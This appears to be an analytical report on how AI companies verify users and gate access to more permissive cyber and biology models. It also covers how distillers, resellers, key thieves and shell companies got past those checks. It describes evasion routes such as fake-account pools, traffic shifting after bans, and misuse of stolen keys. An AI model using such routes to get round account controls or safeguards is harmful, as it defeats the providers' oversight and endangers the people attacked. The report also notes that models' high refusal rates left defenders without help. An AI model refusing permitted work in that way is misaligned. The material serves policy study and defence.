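Anthropic has described the scope of its checks in at least three ways. When the checks began in April 2026, a spokesperson said they applied to "a small number of cases" of potentially fraudulent or abusive activity, according to Business Today (2026). The June statement limited them to flagged users who may want to appeal, and relied on a post by Anthropic employee Thariq Shihipar, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic says Claude may want to see your ID* (2026). The spokesperson would not say how many users that covered.

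These two descriptions are compatible, since the owner of an account flagged for suspected fraud may want to appeal. The help page is broader, and its list of triggers ends with "other safety and compliance measures", which could include almost anything.

The help page is probably the better guide to what a user may face now, because Anthropic has revised it since the June statement. In late August it covered only verifying individuals. By early November it also covered organizations, which must give a legal name, address and registration number. The person applying on the organization's behalf must also show a photo ID. The spokesperson's description may have been accurate in June, but a developer who relies on it today could face unexpected requirements.

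Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since July 8, 2026, allows the company to ask for proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances", without defining them. According to PPC Land, this can involve a picture of the document, details printed on it such as its number and the holder's birth date, a selfie or face video, and templates of the face's geometry. Anthropic may also keep the result of the check.

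The changes described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* apply only to the Free, Pro and Max plans, not to Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform. The new policy covers Marlpit's freelancer, who pays for his own Claude subscription, but not Marlpit's API account. Anthropic can still ask Marlpit for business verification under its commercial terms.

### Misuse, region and age

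A company may ask for the same passport for three quite different reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

To prevent misuse, the company needs to recognize a person who comes back and ensure that one person can't hold fifty accounts, which matters more than knowing the person's name. Huxiu adds another sensible reason for a check: once an AI agent can book flights or move money, the provider wants an identifiable person to be responsible for its actions. Huxiu also claims that Anthropic's policy ties verification to complex agent tasks, but Anthropic's own summary presents the two as separate changes and gives safety and security as the reason for verification.

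To enforce regional restrictions, a company needs to know where a customer is, or sometimes which country they belong to. OpenAI blocked access to its services in China in 2024, and the forum guide warns that requests from an unsupported country can lead to a ban. As of late August 2026, Anthropic also listed creating an account from an unsupported location among its reasons for bans. Companies can estimate location from an internet address and a payment card, though a customer can disguise the address and borrow a card. An ID shows who issued it but not where the customer is. For example, a Chinese engineer living in Lisbon has a Chinese passport.

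Nationality became important in June 2026, when the US government blocked foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A passport can show whether a person in Texas is a US citizen, which an internet address can't. Techzine suggested that Anthropic might have revised its privacy policy to make the models available again, but Shihipar denied that the revision was connected to their release. The timing supports him, since Huxiu reported that Anthropic emailed users about the new policy on June 10, before the block, which came just before the following weekend.

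OpenAI checks users for sanctions when they sign up. Persona says in a customer story that its software compares new users with more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. OpenAI chose this approach partly because it thought asking everyone for ID would be excessive. The software handles more than 99 percent of users automatically, in about 18 milliseconds each.

OpenAI had 100 million active users when it was choosing a supplier, so wrongly flagging one percent of them would have produced a million cases to review. Persona adjusted the matching rules and reduced the number of hits by more than 40 percent. Persona doesn't report whether the new rules also missed people who were on a list. A sanctioned person can still type a false name, because this check compares names without verifying them.

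OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes a stronger check for users whose eligibility is in doubt. The company "occasionally" asks them for more information, which may include a government ID, and makes no exceptions.

Age requires the least information of the three, since the company only needs to know whether the user is at least 18 and doesn't need a name. OpenAI's age prediction software can therefore start with an estimate, based on signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave. If the software estimates that the user may be under 18, the account stays open but moves to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits content such as graphic violence and sexual roleplay. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age.

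An adult can then prove their age through Persona with a live selfie, an ID, or both, depending on the country. In Italy, Persona may require both. The user may cover the ID number before uploading the document. OpenAI stops predicting the user's age once they have verified it. An adult who would rather not verify their age can keep using the teen version.

This design spares most adults from showing a document. The burden falls on adults whose habits resemble a teenager's, and OpenAI has to analyze everyone's behavior to find the few people it needs to ask. The prompts also can't correct the error when the software classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, because the teenager has no reason to report it.

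Anthropic requires all Claude users to be adults, so users who fail an age check lose access. It uses Yoti, another outside verifier, which can estimate age from a selfie, according to SQ Magazine. In some US states it also relies on app stores. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws there require the stores to verify users' ages and share the information with app developers. Huxiu reports that more than 25 US states require some form of age verification, and that companies in Britain can face fines of up to 10 percent of global revenue. Age requirements are therefore the most likely reason for ordinary chatbot users to face document checks, whatever happens to rules about misuse.

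### Other American companies and China

It is less clear what Google, Meta and xAI ask of the people who use their models. Google's closest equivalent to OpenAI's age prediction is on YouTube rather than Gemini. YouTube estimates whether users are under 18, regardless of the birthdate they gave, and applies its teen protections to those it estimates are. Meta's download form for its open-weight Llama 3 models asked for a name, date of birth, country and affiliation, but not for a document to verify them.

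Article 24 of China's 2017 Cybersecurity Law requires certain companies to obtain users' real identity details at sign-up and to refuse service to anyone who withholds them. It applies to companies that offer internet access, phone service, domain registration, instant messaging or a place to publish information.

China's rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, apply this principle to software that generates text, images, sound or video. Under Article 9, a provider must verify users' real identities through a mobile phone number, a national ID number, an organization's registration code or a state online identity service. It may not let unverified users publish information through the service. The regulator's April 2023 draft of a separate regulation on generative AI repeated the duty to collect real identities. The final version omitted it, but the deep synthesis rules still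 cover most generative AI.

Chinese phone companies must check a customer's ID before they activate a SIM card, so anyone who signs up for DeepSeek's chatbot with a mainland number has already shown ID to a phone company. DeepSeek needs only the number and a one-time code, and the authorities can get the person's name from the phone company. The state's voluntary online identity service, whose rules took effect in July 2025, lets people confirm their identity without giving a platform their name or ID number.

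This system covers a whole population at very little cost to each AI company, which no American check comes close to doing. But it depends on a government that requires ID for every phone, and it makes it very difficult to ask a chatbot questions anonymously. It can also fail when someone uses another person's SIM card.

### Choices for the designer

A company that checks everyone doesn't have to detect misuse before asking for a name. This suits a small service with dangerous capabilities. A chatbot company with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect an enormous number of passports to find a few offenders, and would turn away people who have no ID or won't share it. Checking only flagged accounts, as Anthropic described its practice in June, avoids most of this. But the check comes after the suspicious activity, and a flagged attacker can abandon the account and open another.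 OpenAI's approach for developers lies between these, checking anyone who wants particular models or features. This seems the best default for an API, provided the company chooses features that carry more risk.

Whether to verify a person or an organization depends on who can misuse the access. An ID links an account to someone the AI provider can ban and the police can find, and it works for freelancers who have no company. But a founder who verifies a company's account with her passport may later leave, and the passport contains no information about the company. Registration records cover the company, but registering one is cheap in many countries, and the records don't identify who is using the account. Anthropic asks organizations for both an ID and registration records, which is reasonable if the applicant will control access for many others.

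One check is usually enough to establish that a user is an adult, because that won't change. A user's location can change, so a company that enforces regional restrictions has to check it again, though usually without a new document. The argument for repeated checks is strongest when the aim is to prevent misuse, since accounts can be sold or stolen. A new selfie would reveal a new owner only if the verifier had kept the original selfie, its template or the ID photo for comparison. Persona couldn't make that comparison with the images from OpenAI's age checks, because it deletes them within a week. A company that wants to repeat checks but store little data could ask for a new document only when something important changes, such as the account's owner, payment details or level of access.

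## Deciding who may use the most dangerous capabilities

After verifying a customer, a developer still has to decide what its models will do for that customer. Cybersecurity and biology are the hardest cases, because preventing an attack often takes the same knowledge as carrying one out. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all let approved customers use models that refuse fewer security requests, and differ mainly in how they choose those customers.

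### Why the same request gets different answers

A request to find the vulnerabilities in a piece of code may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or a thief who wants to use them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses this example to explain why the company's earlier restrictions hindered honest work. If the request can be judged only by its wording, a model must help both people or refuse both. Refusing both leaves defenders without help, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from all the leading models. The user's identity is some evidence of their intent, though not proof.

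The general approach has been called "structured access" since 2022, when the researcher Toby Shevlane published a paper of that name. Until then, people who worried about dangerous AI research had mostly debated whether to publish it. Shevlane pointed out that a model is also a tool, which people can use on the developer's computers without receiving a copy. The developer can then allow safe uses and block dangerous ones, as long as users can't get around the limits by altering the model. Some developers were already doing this in a simple form. Shevlane thought the technology and the institutions around it needed much more work, and access tiers are one attempt to improve them.

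OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how responses can differ by level of access. When asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React Server Components, which programmers use to build websites, the ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses and offers to write a scanner that finds affected systems. For a customer with trusted access, the same model writes the exploit and a vulnerable test server to try it on. GPT-5.5 refuses to run the exploit against a live target even with trusted access, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for a smaller group, goes ahead. OpenAI chose these examples, but they show that it treats building an attack in one's own lab very differently from using it on a machine that may belong to someone else. The model can't reliably determine who owns the machine, so OpenAI has to rely on what it knows about the customer.

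To make a model refuse less, a company may have to change both the separate screening software that blocks suspicious requests and the model itself, which the company has trained to decline some requests. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) includes an internal test of how often models carry out requests for advanced attack techniques, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent of them with the screening software on and 2.0 percent with it off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95 percent. Turning off the screening software therefore made almost no difference for the most aggressive work, although OpenAI says doing so helps with everyday defensive work such as investigating a break-in.

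### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online to get fewer refusals, and a few invited organizations could get more permissive models. In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company also added higher levels of access. Customers at the top level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which can examine compiled software for flaws without the source code.

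US government agencies could not get that model at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. A week later, OpenAI demonstrated it to about 50 federal cyber defenders, and a source told Axios that government applicants were going through the same vetting as companies (*OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*, 2026). Only official testers seem to have had a separate route. OpenAI gave the model to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute for evaluation.

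In August, OpenAI introduced the two current tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Since then, the program has come to control access to more capable models as well as more permissive ones. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. But GPT-6 Cyber, released on November 5, outperforms the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. Researchers used it to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, including 588 that were previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, but OpenAI still added an approval step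 above Red for access to it.

The current rules, from OpenAI and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, are as follows:

| Access | Who can get it | Models that refuse less | Main security requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, individual | Adults with an eligible paid plan, in supported regions | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models | A physical security key and a second secure way to sign in |
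| Blue, organization | Approved companies and governments | The same models | Use only by approved staff or in approved internal API projects |
| Red | Approved businesses | The Blue models, newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Cyber | The limits for Blue organizations, plus single sign-on |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red customers with separate approval for this model | GPT-6 Cyber | The Red requirements, plus, by default, API access only from listed network addresses |

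Blue customers are at a disadvantage with the newest models. Blue access does not reduce refusals for individuals on GPT-6.2 Astra, so a freelance researcher has to choose between the best general model and an older one that refuses less. OpenAI is working to reduce refusals for Blue customers on GPT-6 Astra, the version before GPT-6.2 Astra.

The security requirements are meant to keep thieves out of approved accounts. A physical key is a small device that the user plugs in or taps when signing in. Unlike a password, it can't be typed into a fake website, and the user can't copy the secret on it. It also makes selling access a little harder, since a buyer needs the key as well as the password to sign in independently. Single sign-on makes employees log in through their company's system, so the company can shut out someone who leaves. A list of allowed network addresses blocks a thief using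 a stolen API key from any other address.

OpenAI requires individuals to set up this security before they can start identity verification. If they later turn it off, they can lose their approval and would then have to verify their identity again and reapply. This is stricter than the usual practice of checking a passport once, and it makes sense for access that others may try to steal.

### Approval, switching on and resale

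A company that wants Daybreak first fills in an intake form. Its contact person then receives an email from Persona and completes the business verification. OpenAI separately checks whether the company is eligible and suitable, and tells the company which tier, models and users it has approved. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Buying a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

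Reduced refusals are off by default, so nothing has changed yet for the company's employees. For people who sign in through ChatGPT, an owner of the company's workspace has to turn them on for particular roles. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, each employee must also turn on a setting before making a request. For the API, an owner has to turn on Daybreak for a particular project, which can't be the default project. For newer models, the API request must also specify Daybreak access, or the usual safeguards apply.

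This is a nuisance to set up, and part of OpenAI's help material is for approved customers who can't work out why the model still refuses their requests. Some refusals remain even when everything is turned on. But a company with 5,000 employees can get approval without giving all of them a more dangerous model, and an approved tester who is only drafting an email can use a model with more safeguards.

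Approved customers may not resell their access, build it into a product or pass other people's requests through it. Amazon's cloud also sells Daybreak access, but OpenAI still has to approve each customer. A company that wants to serve its own customers can apply to the OpenAI partner program, in which OpenAI's engineers help build the product and its safeguards.

The ban on serving outsiders creates a problem for Marlpit Security, the invented Lisbon firm. Marlpit is allowed to test a client's systems with explicit authorization, but OpenAI's onboarding guide limits use to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which is exactly what Marlpit sells. OpenAI may mean only that clients can't use the model themselves. A careful founder would get a written answer from OpenAI before testing a client's network.

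Approved customers can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI once corrected a technical error in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts. It emailed the owners asking them to reapply under the current eligibility rules, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI apologized in a public notice but didn't describe the error or say how many accounts it affected. If the error had let people through without a proper check, cutting them off at once was reasonable. But researchers who had followed the rules also lost a tool they used for work, and those approved under easier rules now had to meet stricter ones.

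### Anthropic's chosen partners

Anthropic at first chose the users itself. On April 7, 2026, it announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive security work. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participants. Roughly 40 more organizations that build or maintain critical software got access.

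According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the purpose was to give defenders a head start. The choice of partners fits that purpose because a small number of recipients can protect a very large number of people. When Apple fixes a flaw in its software, for example, it protects everyone who installs the update. By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organizations.

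In the same month, Anthropic began offering a model of this class to the public under another name, Claude Fable. According to mythos.one's unofficial guide, *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable declines high-risk requests about cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to a weaker model, while Mythos answers more of them for vetted users. Ordinary customers can therefore use the new model for nearly everything else without waiting for Anthropic to vet them.

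The US government has also influenced who gets Mythos. After the June block on foreign users, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some US organizations with the government's approval, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

In October, Anthropic opened the Mythos models to many more applicants. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers:

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
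|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether flaws are real | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Penetration testing and writing exploits | Organizations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations | Up to 25 | None |

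Glasswing members moved into the top tier without needing new approval for current models. Individuals with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for the bottom tier if they pass an ID check and describe their security work. In April, Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous to release widely. Six months later, a freelancer could apply to use a newer Mythos model, though with more safeguards than a testing firm would have.

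Anthropic retains most customers' data and, by default, requires human review of requests that its software flags. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support that review, so most customers who use Claude through Bedrock can't join the program there, even if they are trustworthy.

### Marlpit applies

Marlpit needs Red Team Access to write exploits with Claude. Suppose the firm is three years old and two of its employees hold recognized certificates in offensive security. One founder, who is an administrator of Marlpit's API account, applies for access. She completes Anthropic's identity and business checks and describes the firm's work.

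Next she has to prove that Marlpit is a testing firm. One strong credential in the firm's name would be enough, such as an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a flaw. Marlpit has neither, so it must meet all four requirements for smaller firms. Its registration must be at least a year old, and it must have public information about its testing services and at least two certified testers. It must also supply a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers links to public registries that it can check independently, and warns that a screenshot or a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

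The security requirements are harder for Marlpit to meet than the paperwork. The founder has to attest that the firm uses phishing-resistant logins, company email accounts, company-controlled devices, limits on outgoing network connections and background checks. The freelancer meets almost none of these requirements, because he works on his own laptop in another country and sometimes logs in with a founder's password. Marlpit can give him a laptop and an account, run a background check and name him as part of the team, or it can do this work without him. If he applied alone, he could get only Defense Access.

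While Anthropic reviews its application for the higher tier, Marlpit can use Defense Access if it qualifies. If Anthropic rejects the application, Marlpit can reapply after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

If Anthropic approves the firm, Marlpit still can't use the access for clients, because the approval covers only work on Marlpit's own systems. Client work needs a second application, for what Anthropic calls a managed service, which Anthropic aims to decide on in about a week. The founder has to explain how the service runs and name a security contact and the company officer who signs off. Marlpit's staff must operate the model and review the results, and clients may receive only the finished report.

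Marlpit's code-checking tool needs a third application. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products only if customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Marlpit's clients can currently type instructions to the model, so Anthropic won't yet consider the tool. Marlpit would have to redesign it so that clients only submit their code and receive a processed list of flaws. Even then, the tool would have to run with Defense Access.

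Some work remains off limits in every tier. For example, Anthropic prohibits denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops responding. If a client wants to know how much traffic its website can withstand, Marlpit will have to use another tool.

This process takes weeks, and Marlpit may lose some of its freelancer's time. A client reference is some evidence that the firm does honest work, but Anthropic relies on Marlpit's word for much of the rest, including the background checks.

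### Google and the programs for biology

Shao reports that Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind Program. In late October 2026, Google also opened its stronger Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Carbon restriction applied to any use of the model, not just to use without cyber guardrails.

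Biology has had similar programs for longer. In 2025, OpenAI announced a Life Science Research Special Access Program in its system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. Approved customers working in fields such as biodefense would get a less restricted model that would answer questions in detail even when the answers could be used for both help and harm, but would still try to block help with weapons. OpenAI said it would consider each customer's professional purpose and biosafety and security controls.

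A company can't simply reuse its cybersecurity approvals for biology. Anthropic's cyber program changes only the cyber safeguards, so Marlpit would get the same refusals as before if it asked about a dangerous virus. Biology also requires different evidence. A penetration tester can show permission from the network's owner, but a disease has no owner who could consent to research on it. The nearest equivalent is oversight by a laboratory's safety committee or an employer. This favors researchers at established institutions, who can easily document their oversight, over capable scientists at new companies. The case for caution is also stronger in biology, because a software company can release a fix for a newly discovered flaw within days, while developing a vaccine takes far longer.

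### Who should decide

When OpenAI expanded its program in April, it argued for "clear, objective criteria", such as strong identity checks, and said it wanted to automate the process over time. The company didn't think it was practical or appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. Axios contrasted this approach with Anthropic's decision to give Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations.

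Public criteria for access have advantages over private selection. A regional hospital has as much reason to protect itself as JPMorganChase, but it is much less likely to be on an AI company's list of partners. If the criteria are public, the hospital can see which requirements it doesn't meet, work to meet them, and object if the company still turns it down. When a company chooses privately, outsiders can't tell whether it favored the organizations best able to fix important software or its existing business partners. Amazon and Google, for example, are in Glasswing and are also investors in Anthropic.

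Selection is faster than reviewing thousands of applications, which matters when a new model is suddenly much better at hacking than the last one. The developer can call the makers of the most widely used software the same day. It can also watch 50 customers more closely than 5,000. Public criteria help impostors too, since a criminal group that knows it needs a year-old company and two certified testers can start preparing.

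Objective criteria work much better for identity than for trustworthiness, which is the main difficulty for OpenAI's position. Its own higher tiers therefore depend on judgment. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber first to a select group of Red customers, and an applicant can't measure its own "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem".

Anthropic now publishes a more detailed list of acceptable evidence than OpenAI does, but it also keeps considerable discretion. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons an organization might not get access, including the laws of the country where it operates and the risk that somebody could force it to hand over the capabilities. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. These concerns are sensible, but an honest firm can do little about them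 and may never learn which one counted against it.

Governments may also take part in the decision. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so access for a company that tests a European power grid may depend partly on a foreign government's opinion. Anthropic says it is working with US officials to make more organizations eligible, including abroad.

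The European Union largely lets developers decide who may use their models' most dangerous capabilities. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary set of commitments that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code lists limiting API access to vetted users as one example of a safety measure, along with others such as filtering requests and training a model to refuse. Developers must choose measures appropriate to the risk, but the code doesn't require vetting, define who counts as vetted or give rejected customers a right to appeal.

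The code is more specific about independent evaluators, the outside experts who test models for serious risks. Developers who sign it generally have to give enough evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must publish suitable criteria for assessing evaluators' applications. So regulators can ask for public criteria even for very sensitive access. They could extend the same duty to programs for defenders without deciding themselves who gets access.

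Selection is easiest to defend shortly after a new capability appears, when a few software makers can fix flaws that affect everyone. It becomes harder to justify as months pass and other defenders remain shut out, especially if attackers are getting similar tools elsewhere. A developer could announce at launch when applications will open and what evidence it will accept. It could also give rejected applicants at least a general reason. Anthropic opened applications after six months, but smaller firms could have prepared more easily if they had known the date and the requirements in April.

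## Whether the checks keep malicious users out

An approved customer can still misuse an account, sell it or lose it to a thief. Verification can't prevent any of this, because it happens before the customer starts using the account. No AI company has published a measurement of how much misuse its identity checks prevent. The best evidence comes from cases where attackers got in, and from older identity rules for phones and banks.

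### What has to follow approval

The developer first has to notice the misuse. Software can scan requests and block some as they arrive, but a request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. Any office worker might write that prompt, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability, suggest that somebody is collecting answers to train a rival model.

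The developer then has to find the attacker's other accounts. Anthropic linked the accounts in one campaign through shared payment methods, identical patterns of use and coordinated timing. It also tries to identify the organization behind a group of accounts so that it can act against every account, since closing one achieves little if the same people have many others.

After banning the accounts, the developer can warn others. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation. One company may therefore see only part of what they do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating a Cambodian scam ring after a lead from WhatsApp and later shared what it learned with other companies and the authorities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also work together against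 model copying through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026).

These warnings mostly contain technical signs of an attack, not passport details. Anthropic says ID data stays between the user, Persona and itself unless the law requires otherwise. This protects honest users, but it also means someone Anthropic bans after a passport check may be able to show OpenAI the same passport.

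If a developer verified every customer but monitored nobody, it would learn of an attack only when a victim or the police got in touch. Suppose the freelancer at Marlpit Security, the invented Lisbon firm, copied a client's database over a weekend. OpenAI would already have a founder's ID on file, but it would help only once the police began looking for the freelancer on Monday. Apart from deterring people who expect to be traced, a check without monitoring mainly helps investigators after the harm.

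### How rivals copied Claude through fake accounts

The largest known tests of account checks are attempts to copy Claude by distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. Developers often distill their own models, but Anthropic forbids others to distill Claude. It also doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million of them. In June it accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, in a letter to two US senators that The Standard described. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers further campaigns:

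| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax | Disclosed February 23 | Over 16 million | About 24,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 |
| Alibaba (June letter) | April 22 to June 5 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba (September count) | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 on the busiest day |
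| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one network |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day campaign |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |

The two Alibaba counts overlap in time, so they can't be added together.

The companies mostly reached Claude through resellers that held many accounts with false identities and stolen access. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers, which made it harder to spot.

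The campaigns disclosed in February took place before Anthropic began asking Claude users for ID in April. Anthropic probably had some narrower checks already, because it responded by strengthening verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that fraudsters exploited most. A strict limit of one account per person might have made a real difference, because the resellers would have needed about 24,000 people or convincing identities, with each account producing only about 670 exchanges on average.

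Alibaba's campaign is stronger evidence against ID checks, since it began after Anthropic introduced them. But Anthropic was then checking only a small number of cases, and it is not clear how many of the 25,000 accounts it asked for ID. The campaign shows that selective checks failed to prevent copying on a huge scale, though it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if every customer had to pass a check.

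The September figures suggest that even a universal identity check, with one account per person, would work only if the developer also limited or monitored how much each account did. On its busiest day, Alibaba's network held nearly 3 million exchanges through more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. At that rate, about 210 accounts could have produced February's 16 million exchanges in 90 days. A large company could easily find 210 people willing to show a genuine ID.

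Banning has also had mixed results. Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, so checks added a few weeks after a launch may come too late.

Anthropic can now demand ID from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those that fail. Checking these accounts is sensible because few honest customers show such signs. Figures on how many accounts pass, fail or leave when asked for ID would show whether the check works, but Anthropic hasn't released any.

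Some evidence for strict access is encouraging. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it doesn't offer to the general public. Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from the public Claude Fable, but gave up because of its safeguards and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model. However, the Chinese companies may have left Mythos alone because easier targets were good enough. A Russian-speaking criminal group provided a better test when it tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model and failed each time.

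### When the name on the account is genuine

That same group did succeed at something easier, which was breaking into an AI vendor and stealing API keys, the secret codes that let a customer's software use its account. It then used them to attack other organizations. A political hacker used stolen keys for a month, and criminals whom Anthropic links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks.

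Verification would not have prevented any of this, because the keys belonged to real customers who might have passed every check. It could make matters worse, because a thief with Marlpit's key would also have its extra permissions, and the police would first suspect Marlpit. The monitoring software would not easily distinguish the thief's requests from Marlpit's own. Limits on where a key works, like those OpenAI requires for GPT-6 Cyber, are more useful here than checking a founder's identity again.

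Resellers cause a similar problem, because the developer may know who holds an account without knowing who is using it. Anthropic found one account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. One customer spent about an hour using Claude to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus. The research could have helped people make such viruses weaker or more dangerous. Anthropic would have learned nothing about the scientist or the laboratory by checking the account holder.

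Another reseller ran a platform for dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind it and worked with partners to shut down the network that carried the traffic. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. A reliable identity check on those subscriptions would at least have slowed the operator down. But the platform's users also kept reaching Claude through companies that had arrangements with Anthropic to store no data, and a check on consumer subscriptions would have missed them.

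Malicious users can also get past business verification with a shell company, which can have genuine registration papers. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. To catch such a company, a developer would have to trace its owners, and the owners on paper may be stand-ins.

Even someone with a good professional record can be malicious. One attacker claimed to have received bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, he had the kind of record that trusted-access programs look for.

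Governments are harder still to keep out. Anthropic linked one group, which attacked Ukrainian and other European targets, to a Russian espionage operation. A government can issue a genuine passport in a false name, which would pass any test of the document. The check may still slow its agents down, and a record of their documents could help investigators link later accounts.

### What OpenAI and Google have found

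Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Monitoring therefore finds abuse, but this count doesn't measure how much remains, and a rising count could mean more attackers or better detection.

*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two more networks of accounts, both probably run by people who had disguised their location in China, where OpenAI blocks access. One network wrote posts blaming data centers for high electricity prices, and the other made cartoons attacking US tariffs. Nothing suggests that the users had to show ID, which ordinary ChatGPT users rarely do. An ID check might have driven them away or led them to look for someone else's ID. But most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response,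 so keeping these people out would have prevented very little harm.

Google (2026) reported in February that private companies around the world were frequently trying to copy its models, and that it had disabled the accounts involved. One of these attempts used more than 100,000 prompts, and the copiers had legitimate access, according to PC Gamer's *Google has published a list of ways AI is currently being used*. A real company with valid documents would probably pass business verification, so Google had to rely on monitoring what customers did.

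Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts in bulk to get anonymous access to premium models, often by abusing free trials. If ID checks required a different real person for every trial, some of these operations would no longer be worth running.

The same researchers found criminals planning a mass attack with a previously unknown software flaw. They had high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to find and exploit the flaw, but didn't think the model was Google's Gemini. Google could warn the software's maker, but it had no account to ban, and even perfect identity checks on its own customers would have made no difference.

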